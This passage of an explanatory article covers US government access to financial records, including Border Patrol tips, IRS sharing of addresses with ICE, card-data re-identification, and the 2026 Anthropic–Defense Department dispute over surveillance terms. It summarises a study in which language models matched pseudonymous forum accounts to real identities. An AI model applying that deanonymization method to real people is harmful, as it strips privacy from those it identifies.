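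The tip was partly right, because Olson was carrying a drug that is illegal under federal law. But the pattern may have had an innocent source. A cannabis farm pays its workers with money from cannabis sales, so a worker's bank records could resemble a dealer's. If that was what Phelps noticed, the same pattern would fit every employee of a licensed farm. Nobody outside the agency can check, because Phelps did not describe the payments.

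His account also doesn't establish that AI was involved. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) claims that the government feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm, but the passages it quotes show only that an agent searched databases and thought he saw a pattern. He might have used a trained classifier or a fixed rule, or read a suspicious activity report that a bank had filed. The word "predictive" in the team's name doesn't show which of these he did.

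CBP told 404 Media that it uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to allocate resources and identify threats, and that it follows the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements. It refused to discuss its data sources, methods or targeting criteria, saying disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. It also would not say whether it gets warrants for the financial information. An agency can reasonably hide the exact payment pattern that triggers a tip, since smugglers would avoid it, but disclosing whether a judge approves access to the records would not help smugglers.

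In October, *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, called on lawmakers to restrict the practice. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists no court action on the financial checks.

### How a traffic offence replaces the real reason

The Supreme Court ruled in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that the police may stop a driver for a genuine traffic offence even if they have another motive. Olson was stopped for an obstructed plate, so the financial analysis did not have to meet any legal standard of accuracy. Officers still need consent or good grounds to search a car, but they can obtain either by talking to the driver during the stop.

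Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the Border Patrol appeared to be engaged in parallel construction. In this practice, investigators build a second account of how a case began to hide the first. In 2013 Reuters reported that a Drug Enforcement Administration unit had instructed agents to do this with tips from intelligence agencies. The practice harms defendants because they can't challenge a mistaken tip they don't know about.

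There is more evidence about the Border Patrol's use of travel data. The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that read licence plates. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, and a person reviews the flag. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route.

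One driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, was taking packages from immigrants in South Carolina to their families in Mexico. Police in Texas stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, officially for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the cash came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and gave up trying to seize the money and the vehicle, but his employer estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

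Alek Schott, from Houston, had made an overnight business trip towards the border. Sheriff's deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One of them, Joel Babb, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott is suing, and his lawyers take this to mean that most such searches find nothing.

A former agent told Tau and Burke that a plate-reading programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no seizure based solely on licence-plate patterns. Precision could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 85%, and neither figure comes from a count of all stops. Court records can't provide that count because drivers who aren't charged seldom learn about the tip, and Olson learned about his only because prosecutors charged him.

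One argument for the tips is that officers can't stop everyone with a dirty plate, so they may as well start with the likeliest smugglers. Auditors can use red flags to choose which contracts to audit for a similar reason. An honest supplier can show an auditor the invoices, but a driver who thinks the stop is about a licence plate has no reason to explain his bank account.

### Why bank records may not need a warrant

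The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection does not cover a customer's bank records. Investigators had suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey still and used subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The court reasoned that the records belonged to the banks and that Miller had taken the risk that they would pass on the information he gave them. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

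Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, as Criminal Legal News explains. The Act generally requires federal agencies to use a subpoena, warrant or other formal process to get a customer's bank records, and usually to notify the customer. It has many exceptions, and it does not cover the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act. Because the protection is not a constitutional right, Congress can also narrow it with an ordinary law.

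The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine for phones. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the police had ordered Google to identify phones near a bank around the time of a robbery. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the court considered this a search even though a third party held the data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* notes.

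Defence lawyers could argue that paying by card is just as ordinary, and that a list of card payments also shows where someone has been. Prosecutors could reply that *Chatrie* is about phone locations and *Miller* is about bank records. The defence has the better argument in principle, because a bank's file in 1976 held cheques and deposit slips, while a card history today can show a person's doctor, church, daily route and lunch. Until the Supreme Court accepts that argument, however, lower courts have to follow *Miller*.

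Both American parties have objected to financial surveillance when the other was in power. In *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (December 2024), the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee complained that federal agencies were getting financial data from banks, often without legal process, and warned that such data can reveal a person's "religion, ideology, opinions, and interests". The Republican administration that followed obtained financial records of left-leaning organisations that it never accused of crimes. It did so during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota, according to a New York Times report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The groups under investigation included labour unions.

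DHS has also used section 314(a) of the Patriot Act of 2001 to get financial information without a search warrant, according to Talking Points Memo's *DHS Brings PATRIOT Act Tool to Bear in NSPM-7 Investigation*. NSPM-7 is a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. Under section 314(a), investigators send banks the names of people or groups they suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search for matching accounts. Britain's benefit notices give banks a criterion to search by instead of names. The American search exposes far fewer people, but this narrower scope protects people only if officials have good reasons for the names they submit.

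### Buying and sharing records

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 covers records that an agency gets from a bank, but not those it buys from a data broker, a company that collects personal information from apps, shops and public records and sells it. An agency can therefore buy records for which it might otherwise need a subpoena or warrant. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not pass it.

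CBP has bought sensitive location data this way. EPIC describes the agency's use of Locate X, a product that links a phone's advertising number to locations collected by apps. The resulting history can go back years and reveal whom a person meets. After questions from Senator Ron Wyden's office, CBP said it would stop using such data by the end of September 2023, but it reserved the right to start again if it had a "critical mission need". These purchases don't show that the agency's targeting teams buy financial data.

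Law enforcement agencies can also search wire-transfer records that money-transfer companies have supplied to a database kept by the nonprofit Transaction Record Analysis Center (TRAC). TRAC grew out of a settlement between Arizona's attorney general and Western Union. In *The Intercept* (2025), Abigail Kunkler, a legal fellow at the privacy group EPIC, calls it a "massive grab-bag of data" without oversight.

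The Intercept (2025) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used data on money transfers between the United States and Mexico to find immigrants for deportation. The evidence comes from a criminal case in Hawaii against Gregorio Cordova Murrieta, a Mexican. He was not charged with money laundering or human trafficking, the crimes that officials usually cite to justify monitoring wire transfers. Sending money to relatives in Mexico is legal, but ICE can use any transfer record that contains a name and an address, whether or not the transfer looks suspicious.

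In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to end what he called information silos. It directed agencies to share unclassified records with each other as far as the law allows, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Supporters can point out that an agency often can't detect fraud alone, as in the case of the village official in Ningbo. Opponents can object that people give information to a government office for one purpose and may be harmed when another office uses it for something else.

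In August 2026, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown, both Democrats, asked Congress's auditors to investigate the Department of Transportation over non-financial data, namely airline passenger records. Airlines had allegedly shared these records with federal agencies without warrants, according to Mion (2026) in *Lawmakers seek probe after airlines’ passenger records allegedly shared with federal agencies*.

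### Tax addresses for immigration officers

The clearest test of the limits on sharing involved the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Tax records have stronger legal protection than bank records. After Watergate revealed that the executive branch had used tax information to harass its enemies, Congress barred the IRS from giving return information to another agency unless that agency meets strict conditions, according to a court opinion quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

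One condition is that an agency asking about a taxpayer must supply an address for that person, even if it is requesting a newer one. This works as a form of entity resolution. If the name and old address both match, the IRS has probably found the right person and can supply the newer address. With only a name, it could easily send officers to a stranger's home.

In July 2025 the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people suspected of living in the country unlawfully. Its procedure accepted any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number wasn't a real postcode, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). A request with 00000 in place of an address would have passed. This fixed rule needed no AI. The IRS had shared 47,289 records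 by the time a judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

Several lawsuits over the sharing ran at once, and at first their results seem to conflict:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | District court in Washington, D.C. | Blocked the sharing |
| February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts | Blocked it temporarily in a similar case |
| February 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to block it in another case |
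| September 2026 | The same appeals court | Upheld the November order |

The two appeal rulings answered different questions. In February, Edwards (2026), writing for the court, considered a suit by Centro de Trabajadores Unidos and other groups against the sharing itself. The judges held that the law allows the IRS to disclose an address when it receives a valid request, as Notice & Comment's *D. C. Circuit Review* explains. In September, a panel of the court found that the IRS's procedure for handling requests didn't ensure they were valid.

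Days before the February appeal ruling, the IRS admitted that it had mistakenly shared thousands of immigrants' information, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. The judge who had issued the November order said the admission showed that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell (2026), *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). That is nearly nine in ten of the records it shared. Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that the government's lawyer conceded that the way the programme worked didn't comply with the law, but called this an error and not the policy itself.

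The appeals court disagreed. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" or any other way of checking that each disclosure was legal. When the administration complained that the block hindered law enforcement, she replied that "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court." The government's own concession makes the ruling hard to dismiss as partisan, although all three judges were appointed by a Democratic president. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026) records that 115 members of Congress had backed the challenge.

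The ruling stops the procedure, but ICE has already seen 47,289 addresses, and the IRS can still answer valid requests. Even so, the challengers got further than Olson could, because they had a precise statute to enforce. No law sets comparable conditions on when a Border Patrol agent can tell a state trooper about someone's payments.

### Why removing names protects little

Companies that sell payment data often replace customers' names with random numbers. Re-identification means linking these records back to the people they describe. It is possible because few people shop at the same set of places on the same days.

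The standard experiment on identifying people from card records is *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed three months of records from 1.1 million people in one country. The records had no names or account numbers, only the day, shop and price of each purchase. The researchers picked a few of a person's purchases at random and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. The day and shop of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people, and knowing the rough price made this easier.

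A simple calculation shows why so few purchases are needed. It assumes that each shop a person uses serves one in 1,000 of the 1.1 million cardholders on a given day, and that people choose shops independently.

| Purchases known | Other people expected to have made all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | about 1 |
| 3 | about 0.001 |

Neighbours use the same supermarket and colleagues eat at the same café, so it took four purchases, rather than two or three, to single out 90% of people. De Montjoye and colleagues then made the data less precise by grouping shops by area, purchases into longer periods and prices into wide bands. They could still single out many people with a few more purchases.

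To name the owner of a record that has been singled out, someone still has to know where the person shopped on those days, perhaps from receipts, phone locations or social media posts. Three other researchers objected in *Science* in 2016 that the card data had not gone through established methods of anonymisation, which could have protected it. Their objection was reasonable, but those methods work by removing detail that buyers of payment data pay for.

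Language models make it cheaper to find the outside information. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the writers of pseudonymous posts. One test used people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the obvious identifying details, then had the software try to match the accounts to the profiles. A model extracted clues such as jobs, places and interests, and a search found people with similar clues. A model then compared the best candidates and could return no match.

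In its best test, the method found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none at that precision. The researchers needed people whose identity they could confirm, and users who link their accounts may reveal more about themselves than those who try to hide, so the results are less certain for the most careful users.

The experiment used written posts, not bank records, so the 68% doesn't apply to card data. But the 2015 study shows that four known purchases are usually enough to identify someone in card records, and the 2026 study shows that software can collect scattered facts about a person from the internet. A post about a concert, a restaurant review and a holiday photograph might supply three of the four purchases. A government agency that already has phone locations doesn't need to search for such posts, because it can compare the locations with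 the shops in a card record using an ordinary database query.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly about this kind of analysis. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in July 2025. The contract's terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

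Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can automatically combine such scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" on a huge scale. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's capabilities.

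The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department argued that it obeys the law and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a general can't plan an operation that depends on a tool whose maker may object halfway through.

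Much of the disagreement was about what counts as surveillance. If the word covers only what the law forbids, the department could promise not to conduct surveillance and still analyse millions of records it had bought. Anthropic wanted to rule out that analysis too. The Atlantic reported in March, citing a source familiar with the talks, that the department had wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their card transactions.

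Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, ruling that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain order while it considered the case. Neither decision was a final judgment or settled whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased data on Americans.

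OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement with the department on the night Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted all lawful uses but listed mass domestic surveillance among its exclusions. Critics pointed out that the published wording relied on existing law, which allows the government to buy data. Within days, OpenAI and the department added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and specified that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal information bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement.

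The amended terms of OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department are close to what Anthropic had asked for on purchased data, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken them. An analyst who searches bulk data for foreign agents will also process Americans' records, and might call that unintentional. OpenAI can enforce the clause only if it learns how the department uses the system, and outsiders can't see that. The contract also doesn't bind other agencies, such as the Border Patrol, ICE and the IRS.

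### Does the threat come from AI or from access?

In the documented American cases, most of the harm came from access to the data rather than AI analysis of it. The IRS released addresses after checking for a string of digits. ICE found Cordova Murrieta through records of his money transfers. Phelps had Olson's financial information, and no source shows that he needed AI to interpret it. Of these programmes, only the licence-plate system is known to use an algorithm to flag people, and it analyses travel data.

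AI matters more for what could happen next. For most of the time since *Miller*, the cost of reading records has protected people almost as much as the law has. Suppose that an analyst needs an hour to go through one person's payments for a year. Reading the records of 260 million American adults would take 130,000 analysts a full year. If a language model could do the same for ten cents a person, the whole job would cost $26 million, or about 1% of the $2.7 billion that CBP was due to receive for border surveillance systems alone, according to Tau and Burke. (The hour and the ten cents are invented.) 

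Software can read financial records cheaply, but it would still make many mistakes. With the base rate and error rates from the earlier example of account holders, it would flag about 13 million innocent adults. The police could never investigate them all, so officials would have to choose whom to investigate. A list that long would include many union organisers, journalists and political donors, and an official who wanted to investigate one of them could cite the flag as the reason.

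AI removes a practical limit on surveillance, as those who see it as the main danger argue. But the remedy has to deal mainly with access to financial records, because rules about AI alone would not cover software that uses fixed rules or ordinary database searches. Congress could require a court order before an agency buys or searches Americans' financial records in bulk, and require the police to tell a defendant when a financial flag led to a stop. An AI company's contract can supplement such a law but not replace it. The IRS could have released the 47,289 addresses even if every AI company had refused to work with it, because its software only had to count digits.
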